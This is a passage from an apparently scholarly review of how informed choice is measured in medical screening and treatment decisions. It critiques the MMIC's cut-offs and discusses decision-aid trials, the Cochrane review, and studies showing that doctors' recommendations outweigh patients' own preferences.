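| Poor | Negative | Yes | Uninformed |

Suppose two women, Anna and Beth, fill in the questionnaire. The pass mark for knowledge is five right answers out of eight. The four attitude ratings each run from 1 to 7, so totals range from 4 to 28, and a total above the midpoint of 16 counts as positive.

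Anna gets six questions right, her ratings of 6, 6, 6 and 4 add up to 22, and she has the test, so her choice is informed.

Beth gets all eight questions right. Her ratings are 5, 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 17. She declines the test because she would continue the pregnancy whatever the result. The MMIC classifies her choice as uninformed, although she knows more than Anna and has a good reason for her decision. If she had rated one item two points lower, her attitude would have counted as negative and the MMIC would have classified the same decision as informed.

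The word "uninformed" therefore covers both people who lack knowledge and people whose action does not fit their attitude score. If a study reports only the share of informed choices, readers cannot tell which problem it found.

Dormandy, Tsui and Marteau (2007), in *Development of a measure of informed choice*, compared the results of a later version, written in simpler language, with interviews. Women classified in the interviews as having good knowledge averaged 6.8 on the knowledge questions, and those with poor knowledge averaged 3.2. The attitude scores were closer, at 20.6 for women with positive attitudes and 16.2 for women with negative ones. Later studies have scored these four items from 4 to 28 or from 0 to 24, and 16.2 is above the midpoint of both ranges. If the midpoint were the cut-off, a woman with a negative attitude to the test and an average score for that group would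 be classified as having a positive one.

### Adding deliberation

The MMIC can classify a woman's choice as informed even if she gave the decision no thought. In *Are pregnant women making informed choices about prenatal screening?*, van den Berg, Timmermans-van der Pligt and colleagues (2005) judged the choices of 1,159 women by knowledge and consistency with values alone. Of these women, 83% had sufficient knowledge, 82% chose consistently with their values and 68% met both criteria, which is the share we would expect if the two were unrelated (0.83 × 0.82 = 0.68). Women with sufficient knowledge were apparently no more likely than the others to choose consistently with their values.

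van den Berg's group also developed a version of the MMIC that requires deliberation, meaning that the person has weighed the alternatives. This brings the measure closer to Bekker's definition of an informed decision, which requires reasoning.

Requiring deliberation can greatly reduce the share of choices classified as informed. Lust, Bronsgeest and colleagues (2023), in *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, surveyed 894 Dutch women who had chosen to have a routine scan that checks the fetus for physical abnormalities. About 90% had good knowledge and 93% had a positive attitude, but only 60% had deliberated. The researchers classified 455 of 831 choices (55%) as informed. Another 290 failed only because the women had not deliberated, so without that requirement 745 choices (90%) would have counted as informed.

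Some of those 290 women may not have needed to deliberate again. Most women in the survey already had children, and Lust and colleagues suggest they may have thought the decision through in an earlier pregnancy.

The deliberation scale also relies on women's own reports. They rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5, and a total of 18 or more counts as deliberation. A woman who gives the middle answer to all six statements scores 18, so she counts as having deliberated even though she never agreed that she weighed anything up.

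The same survey found that a midwife or doctor had advised 21% of the women to have the scan, but only one woman in the sample said she felt pressure from a professional. Advice may have influenced many of these decisions without feeling like pressure, and a question about pressure would not detect that influence.

Women who made informed choices had a median decisional conflict score of 12.5, compared with 18.8 for the others. Both are well below 25, and according to the manual, people who score below 25 can be expected to carry out their decisions. Most women who had not deliberated were therefore also comfortable with their choice.

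### Lukewarm attitudes

Ghanouni and colleagues criticise pass marks for knowledge and point out that cut-offs for attitudes are just as arbitrary. Knowledge scores also usually weight every question equally, although a reader who considers overdiagnosis the main harm of screening would want questions about it to count for more.

Three studies classify attitudes differently. Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, counted a score at or above the midpoint as positive. Lust and colleagues classed some women as neutral and excluded them from the analysis. The protocol of another breast screening trial, *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, defines any score below 24 out of 30 as negative. The table shows how each study would classify a woman who chose the middle answer to every attitude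 question and then had the test.

| Study | Possible scores | Her score | Her attitude | Does her choice match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reder and Kolip | −8 to 8 | 0 | Positive | Yes |
| Lust and colleagues | 4 to 20 | 12 | Neutral | Left out |
| *Personalised informed choice* | 6 to 30 | 18 | Negative | No |

Researchers also set knowledge cut-offs for reasons that have little to do with what a person needs to know. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, the protocol for a trial of coaching for people with multiple sclerosis, sets the cut-off at the score that the top 30% of patients reach at the start, so about 70% are classed as having inadequate knowledge at that point, however much they know. *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays*, a study of prenatal testing, required five right answers out of seven because the choice was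 controversial and the researchers wanted to hold their own counselling to a high standard.

These protocols fix the cut-offs before the trial, which prevents researchers from picking the ones that give the best result. The cut-offs may still be wrong, and results from different trials may still not be comparable.

### When nearly everyone wants the test and has it

Even with perfect cut-offs, the MMIC reveals little about concordance when almost everyone has the same attitude and makes the same choice. Van Dijke, Lakeman and colleagues (2021), in *Couples’ experiences with expanded carrier screening*, studied people who had a test for 50 severe inherited disorders before or early in pregnancy. Many had signed up for it themselves, and each test cost €650 for those without a raised risk. Of those analysed, 98% had a positive attitude and all had the test. The study classified 86% of their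 choices as informed.

The match between attitude and action was bound to be about 98%, because everyone acted in the same way. If attitudes and actions had been unrelated, agreement by chance would also have been 98%, so Cohen's kappa is zero:

(0.98 − 0.98) ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 0

Nearly all the variation in the verdicts came from the knowledge test, which required six right answers out of eight, so the 86% is in effect the share of people who passed it.

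The 86% also leaves out 25 people who had the test but held neutral attitudes. Counting their choices as uninformed would lower the share to 86 out of 125, or 69%.

A British study of a blood test for Down syndrome, *Offering non‐invasive prenatal testing as part of routine clinical service*, has the same problem with more serious consequences. It analysed the choices of 197 women, 172 with a positive attitude to the test and 25 with a negative one. It classified 172 choices (87%) as consistent with the women's values and 149 (76%) as informed, but none of the informed choices was a decision to decline. Seventeen women had good knowledge, had thought about the decision and had a negative attitude, but still had the test. These figures suggest that few if any of the women with a negative attitude declined it.

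In a Dutch study by van der Meij and colleagues, *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, 77% of women who accepted prenatal screening made an informed choice, compared with 60% of those who declined. The overall figure was 75%. Overall concordance also hides such differences because most women wanted what the clinic offered. Researchers could guard against this by reporting concordance separately for people with positive and negative attitudes. They would also need to recruit enough people who decline.

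### A trial that kept the components apart

In *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish trial, Gabel, Larsen and colleagues (2020) report knowledge, attitude and uptake separately instead of classifying each choice as informed or not, citing Ghanouni's criticism of arbitrary cut-offs.

The trial concerned a home test for bowel cancer. The analysis covered 1,723 people aged 53 to 74 who had not returned a sample within 45 days of their invitation. All received the standard reminder, and half also received a message with a link to an online decision aid. The aid presented the benefits and harms of screening in 16 steps, each with a question about the person's values.

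In the group with the aid, 42.1% returned a sample, compared with 34.1% of the others, a difference of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 12.6). But the aid had no clear effect on knowledge or attitude. The groups differed by 0.09 points on a seven-point knowledge test and 0.45 points on an attitude scale from 4 to 28, and both differences could be due to chance. Decisional conflict was 1.7 points lower out of 100 in the group with the aid.

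So more people had the test without knowing more about it or liking it much better. Gabel and colleagues suggest that the aid may still have increased informed choice, since most participants already had good knowledge and favourable attitudes. They also acknowledge that the message with the link may have raised uptake simply by acting as a second reminder. Only 43% of the people who received the message said they had used the link.

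If the researchers had used the MMIC, the extra tests would probably have raised the share of informed choices, because a knowledgeable person with a positive attitude moves from "uninformed" to "informed" by having the test. A reminder that contained no information could produce the same increase. Some of these people may have meant to return the sample and forgotten, in which case a reminder helped them act on their values but did not help them decide.

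The knowledge test may also have been too easy to detect an effect, since 49% of participants scored 6 or 7 out of 7 at the start.

### The 2024 Cochrane review

The largest body of evidence on decision aids is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) included 209 randomized trials published up to March 2022, with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, most often about heart treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatment. Nine trials concerned joint replacement. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, material on another subject or nothing at all.

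The table combines the pooled results with the group figures in *Evidence Profile Q1*, a summary by the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO). A risk ratio of 2 means a result was twice as common with the aid as without it. The other effects are differences in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Trials | Usual care | Decision aid | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
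| Choice matches informed values | 21 | 28% | 45% | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) |
| Knowledge | 107 | 58.6 | 70.9 | 11.9 higher (10.6 to 13.2) |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 24% | 46% | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) |
| Feeling uninformed | 58 | 31.6 | 20.9 | 10.0 lower (7.7 to 12.3) |
| Feeling unclear about values | 55 | 28.8 | 19.9 | 7.9 lower (6.0 to 9.7) |
| Clinician controls the decision | 21 | 23% | 15% | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) |
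| Patient controls the decision | 20 | 45% | 55% | Risk ratio 1.22 (1.05 to 1.43) |
| Patient and clinician share the decision | 23 | 36% | 36% | Risk ratio 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |

There is strong evidence that decision aids increase knowledge. The gain was 11.9 points, or about one more right answer on an eight-question test. People who used aids also felt better informed and clearer about what mattered to them. The aids seem to have moved control from clinicians to patients without making shared decisions more common.

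The trials did not show a clear difference in regret between people who used a decision aid and those who received usual care. Across 22 trials, regret was 1.2 points lower with an aid, with a confidence interval from 3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher. Average regret under usual care was only 15.6 out of 100, so the aids had little room to reduce it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that aids do no harm than that they fail to improve decisions.

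The concordance result matters most here, but it is less certain than the others. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it, compared with 107 for knowledge. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates the evidence for concordance as moderate for this reason, and the evidence for the other results above as high. RNAO also reports signs of publication bias. If researchers were less likely to report concordance when an aid had not improved it, the true effect would be smaller than 1.75.

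The results also varied between trials, and I², the share of that variation that chance does not explain, was 92%. Some aids must have worked much better than others, or the trials must have measured different things. The confidence interval of 1.44 to 2.13 describes the average effect and does not predict how well the next aid will work. Leaving out the three trials with a high risk of bias raised the risk ratio to 1.96 but did not make the results more consistent.

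The larger difficulty is that many trials use the MMIC, which never counts a choice as matching "informed values" if the person has poor knowledge. An aid can therefore raise the score by teaching people facts, without bringing their choices any closer to their values. So at least part of the apparent gain in concordance is probably a gain in knowledge, which the review also counts separately.

### Knowledge or concordance: the German mammography trial

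Reder and Kolip report the components in enough detail to check this. They invited 7,400 women aged 50 who were about to receive their first invitation to Germany's breast screening program, and analysed data from 913. All received the program's usual brochure, and half could also use an online aid that showed the outcomes for 200 women with and without screening. Women using the aid sorted each fact as a reason for or against screening, rated its importance and made a choice.

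The researchers measured informed choice with an adapted MMIC, using women's intentions at first and their reported attendance three months later. The table shows the percentages.

| | Brochure only, at first | Decision aid, at first | Brochure only, 3 months | Decision aid, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 31.4 | 66.8 | 40.2 | 51.3 |
| Positive attitude | 87.5 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 84.2 |
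| Informed choice | 28.9 | 61.5 | 30.3 | 39.8 |

At first, informed choice was 2.13 times as common with the aid as without it (61.5 ÷ 28.9), and so was adequate knowledge (66.8 ÷ 31.4). The number of informed choices was 75% of the number of women with adequate knowledge in the aid group (142 and 189) and 73% in the brochure group (89 and 122). These ratios are below 100% partly because the researchers left undecided women out of the informed choice figures. Their similarity suggests that the aid increased informed choice entirely by increasing knowledge. Knowledgeable women who used the aid showed no sign of acting on their attitudes more often than knowledgeable women who had only the brochure.

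That is still a benefit, since a woman who favours screening because she overestimates what it does has not made the choice that her values and the facts would support. But the result should not count as evidence that the values exercise worked.

Most of the gain had also disappeared after three months, with the gap between the groups down from 33 percentage points to 10. One cause was that women with the aid took the first knowledge test straight after receiving it, and by the follow-up many had forgotten too much to pass. Another was that the follow-up measured behaviour instead of intentions. Some women who had planned to attend had not done so, perhaps only because their appointment was still to come. According to RNAO, the trials in the Cochrane review measured concordance soon after people used the aid, so some of their gains may have been equally short-lived.

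The aid briefly made women more hesitant. Among those with a definite intention, 18% of the aid group did not plan to attend, compared with 10% of the other group. Yet three months later, attendance was almost identical, at 62.0% and 61.9%. Regret scores were also similar, at 12.2 and 12.7 out of 100.

### Aids for hip and knee patients

For joint replacement, researchers use the Informed Patient-Centered score. A patient scores 1 if she passes the five-question knowledge test and receives the treatment she says she prefers. Otherwise she scores 0, including when she is unsure what she prefers. The score replaces the MMIC's attitude scale with a direct question about which treatment the patient prefers, so it avoids the problem of lukewarm attitudes. But it cannot show whether the preferred treatment serves the patient's goals.

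Pedersen and colleagues used this score in a trial at two Danish hospitals. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to consult as usual or to receive three hours of training and use a decision aid during the consultation. The aid was a booklet with cards on the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, simple statistics and patients' stories. The analysis included 581 patients with severe osteoarthritis, who filled in the questionnaire a week later.

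The aid made no measurable difference to the score. With the aid, 43% of patients made an informed, patient-centered decision, compared with 44% under usual care. In both groups, 58% passed the knowledge test. Consultations with the aid lasted 29.4 minutes on average, 3.9 minutes longer than those without it. Pedersen and colleagues call the result inconclusive because nobody has established how large a difference in the score would matter to patients.

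The timing may explain the result. Most aids reach patients before the consultation, when they have time to think, but these patients saw the booklet only while talking to the surgeon. Many had also tried other treatments and arrived wanting surgery. In an earlier Canadian trial of 142 knee patients, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, the average knowledge score was 71% with an aid and 47% without one.

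Some decision aids now use AI. In a 2021 randomized trial led by Prakash Jayakumar, patients with knee osteoarthritis who used an AI-enabled aid had higher decision-quality scores than those given educational material. This comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from that of the rest of the aid. Doing so would require comparing two aids that differed only in the AI.

The Danish trial's overall result may also hide a difference between the groups. About 71% of patients with the aid and 74% of those under usual care received the treatment they preferred, which suggests that the aid had no effect on concordance. But most patients wanted surgery, and nearly all of them had it. Among those who preferred to avoid it, just under half of the patients with the aid had an operation within six months, compared with about three quarters of those under usual care.

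These last figures come from small groups, roughly 54 patients with the aid and 31 without, and the difference could be due to chance. Surgeons also chose which patients to enrol, and knee patients in the aid group reported better health at the start. Some patients may have changed their minds as their joints got worse. Still, if surgeons routinely operated on the few patients who had said they would rather not have surgery, a single percentage for all patients would not reveal it.

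## When the adviser recommends against the patient's preference

In the Danish trial of hip and knee patients, about three quarters of the usual-care patients who had wanted to avoid surgery had an operation within six months. Their surgeons may have persuaded them, or they may have changed their minds as their joints got worse. We cannot tell which from their preferences and treatments alone, and the surgeons' recommendations were not recorded.

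### Recording the preference and the recommendation separately

In a better design, researchers ask the patient which option she prefers before she sees the doctor. They then record the consultation, note what the doctor recommends and later look up which treatment she had. If the doctor recommended against her preference, they can see whether the treatment matched the preference or the recommendation.

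Across many patients, researchers can estimate the influence of each with a logistic regression:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × preference + b₂ × recommendation + b₃ × medical facts

Here p is the probability of surgery. Preference is 1 if the patient preferred surgery beforehand and 0 if she preferred exercise. Recommendation is 1 if the adviser recommended surgery and 0 if the adviser recommended exercise. The weight b₁ measures how strongly preferences predict treatment among patients who received the same recommendation, and b₂ measures how strongly recommendations predict treatment among patients with the same preference. The regression behind the Decision Quality Instruments has no term for the recommendation, so it cannot be used to compare the two.

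Suppose a surgeon sees 200 patients with similar knees. Half of them prefer surgery, and the surgeon recommends surgery to half of each group.

| Patient preferred | Surgeon recommended | Patients | Had surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Surgery | 50 | 45 |
| Exercise | Surgery | 50 | 40 |
| Surgery | Exercise | 50 | 10 |
| Exercise | Exercise | 50 | 5 |

The regression that fits these figures is

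ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −2.20 + 0.81 × preference + 3.58 × recommendation

A patient's preference for surgery multiplied the odds of having it by 2.25, while a surgeon's recommendation for it multiplied them by 36. Of the 100 patients who disagreed with their surgeon, 80 did what the surgeon recommended.

The method depends on those disagreements. If the surgeon had always recommended the treatment the patient already preferred, the two middle rows would be empty and no calculation could separate the influence of the recommendation from that of the preference.

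A small b₁ can also mislead. A surgeon who listens carefully may base the recommendation on what the patient wants, so that the patient's preference determines the treatment through the recommendation. A regression that includes the recommendation may then show little or no separate effect of the preference. Researchers should therefore also run the regression without the recommendation, and check whether patients' preferences predict what doctors recommend.

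### A study of early prostate cancer

Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) ran all of these analyses in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*. They followed 257 men at four US veterans' hospitals. The men had low- or intermediate-risk cancers, and both active treatment (surgery or radiation) and surveillance were reasonable options under urologists' guidelines. Active treatment can cause impotence and urinary problems, while surveillance means living with an untreated cancer.

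Every man received a decision aid. Then, before he had his appointment or knew whether he had cancer, a research assistant read him a list of treatments, and he said yes or no to each. The researchers classed him as preferring active treatment, preferring surveillance or neutral. They also measured his anxiety about cancer, which might favour active treatment, and his interest in sex, which might favour surveillance. Coders later used recordings of the appointments to score how strongly the urologist recommended each option.

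Among the 211 men in the analysis of treatments, the treatment closely followed the recommendation.

| Urologist's strongest recommendation | Men | Had active treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Active treatment | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Neutral | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

The men's own preferences had no detectable relationship with their treatment (p = 0.80).

The regression showed the same pattern. Scherr and colleagues began with medical facts, mainly the man's age and his Gleason score, which grades how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. Adding preferences, anxiety and interest in sex did not significantly improve the predictions (p = 0.45), but adding the recommendation did (p < 0.001). The table shows the final model's odds ratios for active treatment, relative to a neutral preference or recommendation.

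| | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Man preferred active treatment | 1.06 | 0.39 to 2.91 |
| Man preferred surveillance | 0.53 | 0.14 to 2.03 |
| Urologist recommended active treatment | 6.28 | 2.09 to 18.92 |
| Urologist recommended surveillance | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.98 |

The intervals for preferences are wide, partly because only 32 of the men preferred surveillance. The point estimates imply that the odds of active treatment were twice as high for men who preferred it as for men who preferred surveillance (1.06 ÷ 0.53), so the study cannot rule out that preferences had some influence. But the same comparison for recommendations gives a ratio of about 27.

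Scherr and colleagues then looked at what the urologists' recommendations depended on, using data from 252 men.

| | Surveillance recommended | Neutral | Active treatment recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred surveillance | 2 | 11 | 28 |
| Neutral | 22 | 24 | 44 |
| Preferred active treatment | 14 | 35 | 72 |
| Gleason score 6 | 34 | 57 | 34 |
| Gleason score 7 | 4 | 13 | 110 |

Urologists recommended surveillance to only 2 of the 41 men who preferred it. They recommended active treatment to 68% of these men and to 60% of the men who wanted active treatment. The Gleason score made a far larger difference. Urologists recommended active treatment to 87% of men who scored 7 and 27% of men who scored 6.

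These men had used a decision aid, which is meant to give patients' preferences more weight, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the result. Scherr's dissertation, *Empowering Patients as Decision Makers* (2017), draws on the same study and compares the two aids the men received. The more patient-centered one increased their interest in surveillance and their wish to take part in the decision, but treatment still mainly followed the recommendation with either aid.

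Eleven of the 211 men had a treatment that was unusual for their age and risk, in most cases because they wanted it. One younger man with an intermediate-risk cancer chose surveillance against his urologist's advice because he could not afford to miss work.

The weakest part of the study is its baseline. Before their diagnosis, the men said which treatment they thought they might have if they had prostate cancer, so some may have been predicting what doctors would do rather than stating what they wanted. Someone who likes the idea of surveillance may also reasonably change his mind when he learns that he has cancer and how aggressive it is, even if nobody recommends anything. A baseline taken after the diagnosis but before the recommendation would separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the recommendation. Most of the urologists were still in training, and more senior ones might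 have handled the conversations differently.

### Preferences measured through trade-offs

A later study led by the urologist Christopher Saigal, *Identification of Preference "Phenotypes" in Men With Prostate Cancer* (2024), used a better measure of what men wanted. Before their visit, 250 men used a decision aid that estimated, by conjoint analysis, how much each man cared about survival, quality of life and recovery time. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the men into three groups according to their priorities.

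One group of men cared most about a quick recovery and least about living longer. A second group had fairly even concerns. The third worried least about recovery time and surgical complications. If treatment had followed the men's priorities, the first group would have had less active treatment than the third. But in a regression that included the doctor's recommendation, a man's group did not predict his treatment, and only the recommendation did.

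This supports Scherr's result with a measure based on goals instead of treatments. It is less conclusive because sorting men into three groups discards the differences within each group, which makes any effect of priorities harder to find. The regression also included the doctor's recommendation, so it would miss any effect that priorities had on treatment through that recommendation.

### Experiments that control the advice

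Both prostate studies observed ordinary care, so a factor the researchers did not measure could explain part of the link between recommendation and treatment. For instance, a man's poor general health might lead his urologist to recommend surveillance and also lead the patient to choose it. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide what the doctor recommends.

Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical decisions in which one option was obviously better for their health. The doctor recommended that option, recommended against it or made no recommendation. The recommendations significantly influenced what people chose, so advice has an effect even when the facts clearly favor one option. The study did not cover preference-sensitive decisions, in which the facts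 do not clearly favor any option.

In another experiment, which used a closer choice, 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis said which of two drugs they would prefer in an imaginary scenario. Each patient then received a made-up recommendation for the other drug and chose again. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched to the recommended drug.

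In both groups, patients who followed the advice were less satisfied with their decision than those who did not, which is some evidence that they had given up something they wanted. However, the patients chose whether to follow the advice. Those who switched may have liked both drugs less from the start, and would then have been less satisfied whatever they chose.

*Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late* (Hamann, Kissling and Mendel, 2016) tested whether stating a preference before receiving advice protects people from being swayed by it. The researchers divided 208 hospital patients with schizophrenia into three groups and again used an imaginary choice between two drugs. The drugs worked equally well but had different side effects, and the researchers designed drug A to be less attractive. One group received no advice, another read the doctor's recommendation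 for drug A together with the descriptions of the drugs, and the third stated a preference before reading the same recommendation.

| Group | Patients | Finally chose drug A |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Recommendation given with the descriptions | 70 | 36 (51%) |
| Recommendation given after a stated preference | 69 | 49 (71%) |

In the last group, 27 of the 47 patients who initially preferred drug B switched to drug A, although Hamann and colleagues had expected people who formed a preference first to keep it. They suggest that the advice may have been more persuasive because it came last, or because the doctor gave it even though the patient had already chosen. Patients may also have taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. No group answered twice without receiving advice in between, so we can't tell how many would have switched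 without it.

Recording a preference before the advice lets researchers detect the adviser's influence, but it does not reduce that influence and may increase it.

Patients who switched felt somewhat less free in their choice than those who kept their first choice, whichever drug that was, although this difference could be due to chance. They also rated the doctor's advice as more helpful, giving it an average of 5.7 out of 7 compared with 4.6.

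### A torn knee ligament

Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned the direction of the advice in *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*. They asked 201 people, nearly all of them university students, to imagine they had torn their anterior cruciate ligament, which helps keep the knee stable. Surgery and physiotherapy are about equally successful for most people with this injury.

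Participants read about both treatments and rated their preference from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). They then watched a simulated consultation in which a doctor explained the options, told them to decide based on their own preferences, and recommended either surgery or physiotherapy. Afterwards they rated their preference again.

The groups had similar preferences before the recommendation. Afterwards, the average preference was 3.5 among people who had heard surgery recommended and 5.6 among those who had heard physiotherapy recommended. The recommendation accounted for about 24% of the variation in final preferences. It also changed people's attitudes to the treatments, which matters for any measure that records people's values after the advice.

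Only 30% of participants named the recommendation as the most important reason for their decision, while 38% named the information they had gained from the consultation. Both study groups had heard the same information apart from the recommendation, so some people may not have realised how much the recommendation had influenced them.

Meinhardt and colleagues also used statements from the Decisional Conflict Scale to measure how certain and satisfied participants felt. Certainty and satisfaction both rose more when the doctor recommended the treatment the participant had already favoured. Agreeing with people is probably the easiest way for an adviser to make them feel sure, and advice that goes against their earlier view may leave some discomfort.

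Telling people that the choice is theirs seems to be a weak safeguard. *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* reports another randomized experiment, in which people watched a video of a doctor presenting two treatments and imagined being the patient. Viewers felt only slightly more able to take part in the decision when the doctor said explicitly that there was a choice and that the patient's views mattered. If the doctor mentioned a favoured treatment, viewers' preferences shifted toward it.

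All these experiments used hypothetical decisions, and people may hold to their preferences more firmly when they have to live with the result. The men in Scherr's study made real decisions, though, and their treatment followed the advice at least as closely.

### Medical information in a recommendation

Following a doctor against one's first preference makes sense if the doctor knows something important that the patient doesn't. Scherr and colleagues take this explanation seriously. The 2012 guidelines from a network of US cancer centers did not list surveillance as an option for men with a Gleason score of 7 and a life expectancy of more than ten years. A large trial later found that surgery cut deaths by 11 percentage points compared with watchful waiting. The benefit was largest for younger men with intermediate-risk cancers, the group to whom the urologists most often recommended active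 treatment.

But the evidence was not decisive. Another trial, in which routine screening had found most of the cancers, showed no survival benefit from surgery. Watchful waiting also differs from the active surveillance offered to the men in Scherr's study. For men with a Gleason score of 6, the urologists were divided, recommending active treatment to 34, surveillance to 34 and neither in particular to 57. The medical facts evidently left more room for preferences in this group, yet preferences had little consistent effect on these recommendations either.

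An adviser who makes a recommendation also has to weigh the facts against each other. The Gleason score helps predict whether a cancer will progress, but it doesn't determine how much risk of impotence a man should accept for a better chance of survival. A urologist who recommends surgery has already made that trade-off, even if no one mentions it. Scherr and colleagues cite research in which rates of surveillance varied widely between doctors, and in which doctors recommended different treatments from the ones they would choose for themselves. These differences suggest that recommendations reflect the adviser's priorities as well as medical knowledge.

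The knee experiment separates the two more cleanly because the recommendation was random and so contained no information about the participant. Participants could not know this, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that patients may assume a recommendation rests on information they were not given. The experiment therefore shows that people give weight to a bare recommendation, but it does not show that they are foolish to do so. Meinhardt and colleagues advise doctors who make recommendations to disclose their reasons and motives. A patient who hears that surgery is best "because it lowers the risk of dying" can at least ask herself whether that is what she cares about most.

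### Whether doctors had already considered preferences

Doctors may also learn what patients want during the consultation and build it into their advice. The men in Saigal's study had low decisional conflict and were highly satisfied, according to Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions*. Saigal's team takes this as a sign that doctors may have considered the men's preferences in ways the software could not measure.

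Low conflict is poor evidence for this, since a confident recommendation can lower it without any discussion of preferences. Scherr's recordings are a more direct test. Urologists asked about the patient's erections or sexual activity in 67% of appointments, but they explored how important sex was to him in only 12% and discussed how his interest in sex related to the treatment choice in 13%.

A urologist might have learned a patient's views at an earlier, unrecorded visit, or might have considered his preference between surgery and radiation, which the main analysis combined into one category. Scherr and colleagues repeated the analysis with the two treatments separated, and their major findings held. The recommendations are therefore unlikely to have already reflected what the men in this study wanted.

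### Patients who want the doctor to decide

Some patients would rather leave the decision to someone else. They may want to follow a recommendation even if it differs from the option they would have picked on their own.

The Control Preferences Scale, which Degner and colleagues published in 1997, is the usual measure of how much control a patient wants over a decision. Sprosen and colleagues describe the original version, which uses five cards, each showing a different role in the decision. The patient decides alone, the patient decides after considering the doctor's opinion, they decide together, the doctor decides after considering the patient's opinion, or the doctor decides alone. The patient ranks the cards from the role she most wants to the one she least wants.

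A patient's full ranking of the five roles can be used to check her answers. If the roles lie on a single line from control to deference, a patient who most wants to share the decision should like the other roles less the further they are from sharing, in either direction. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings fit this pattern, counting every possible favourite role. A ranking that puts the two extremes first does not fit, which suggests that the patient misunderstood the cards or that her preferences do not lie on one line. Many recent studies instead use a single question with five possible answers, which is quicker but does not allow this check.

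Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, combined four surveys in which 7,169 patients with prostate cancer had answered the scale. About 62% wanted to decide together with the doctor, 32% wanted an active role and 5% wanted a passive one. If the men in Scherr's study were similar, a wish to hand over the decision could explain only a small part of the recommendations' influence on them.

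Many more people want a recommendation than want to give up the decision. In Scherr's dissertation, patients or their companions asked for one in about 20% of appointments. The men who asked were more anxious about their cancer and tended to prefer sharing the decision to making it alone. GeriPal, a blog on the care of older and seriously ill people, reports a study of surrogates, who make medical decisions for someone else. The surrogates watched a consultation with two endings, and 56% preferred the one in which the doctor made a recommendation. Some said it relieved them of a burden. Another 42% preferred the ending without a recommendation, some because they thought one would make it harder for families to reach their own decision.

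Withholding advice can also annoy people. Chicago Booth describes research in which people facing difficult decisions did not treat autonomy as the highest standard. The researchers also tested hypothetical investment decisions and concluded that people may want guidance outside medicine too.

Researchers could test how much of a recommendation's influence comes from deference. They would give patients the Control Preferences Scale before the consultation and add another term to the regression:

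b₄ × recommendation × wish to defer

If patients follow recommendations mainly because they want to defer, b₄ should be large and b₂ small. If b₂ stays large, recommendations also determine the treatment of patients who wanted to decide for themselves, which is much harder to defend.

Even a patient who wants to defer to her surgeon may not want the surgeon's priorities to replace her own. She may want the surgeon to work out which treatment best serves her wish to walk without pain, because the surgeon understands the treatments better. The Control Preferences Scale records who the patient wants to make the decision, but not whose values she wants it to serve. A patient could choose the most passive role on the scale and still be dismayed to learn that her surgeon had never considered what she cared about.

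### Asking whether a choice was voluntary

Research on informed consent treats freedom from control as a separate requirement, called voluntariness. Sprosen and colleagues quote a definition in which a person acts voluntarily if they will the action "without being under the control of another's influence". A patient can know all the facts and make a choice that fits her stated values, but the choice isn't voluntary if her family or doctor forced it on her.

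The common measures of informed choice do not score voluntariness separately. The closest item is the Decisional Conflict Scale's single statement about pressure, which counts toward the support subscale.

Consent researchers also measure voluntariness much less often than understanding. In one review that Sprosen and colleagues cover, 156 of 179 questionnaire items concerned knowledge or understanding and only nine concerned voluntariness. Another review looked at 15 studies devoted to voluntariness, 12 of which relied on questionnaires. The most common topics, each covered by seven studies, were whether people felt free to take part, whether they felt free to withdraw, and whether anything had influenced them.

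One such questionnaire is the Decision Making Control Instrument. *Using technology to increase reach and optimize consent experience* used it with people who had just agreed to join a genetic research program. Participants rated nine statements about their control over the decision, using a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Questions like these would be a useful addition to measures of informed choice because they can reveal unwelcome pressure. A patient whose surgeon bullied her into an operation might report the pressure even if she passed the knowledge test and her treatment matched her ratings.

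A high score for felt pressure does not prove that a decision was involuntary. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, people considering a genetic study clearly understood that taking part was voluntary, yet many felt some pressure to join. Half felt a social duty to take part, and 99% had high trust in the researchers. The paper argues that not all pressure is undue influence, and that trust and a sense of duty are a necessary part of recruiting people for research.

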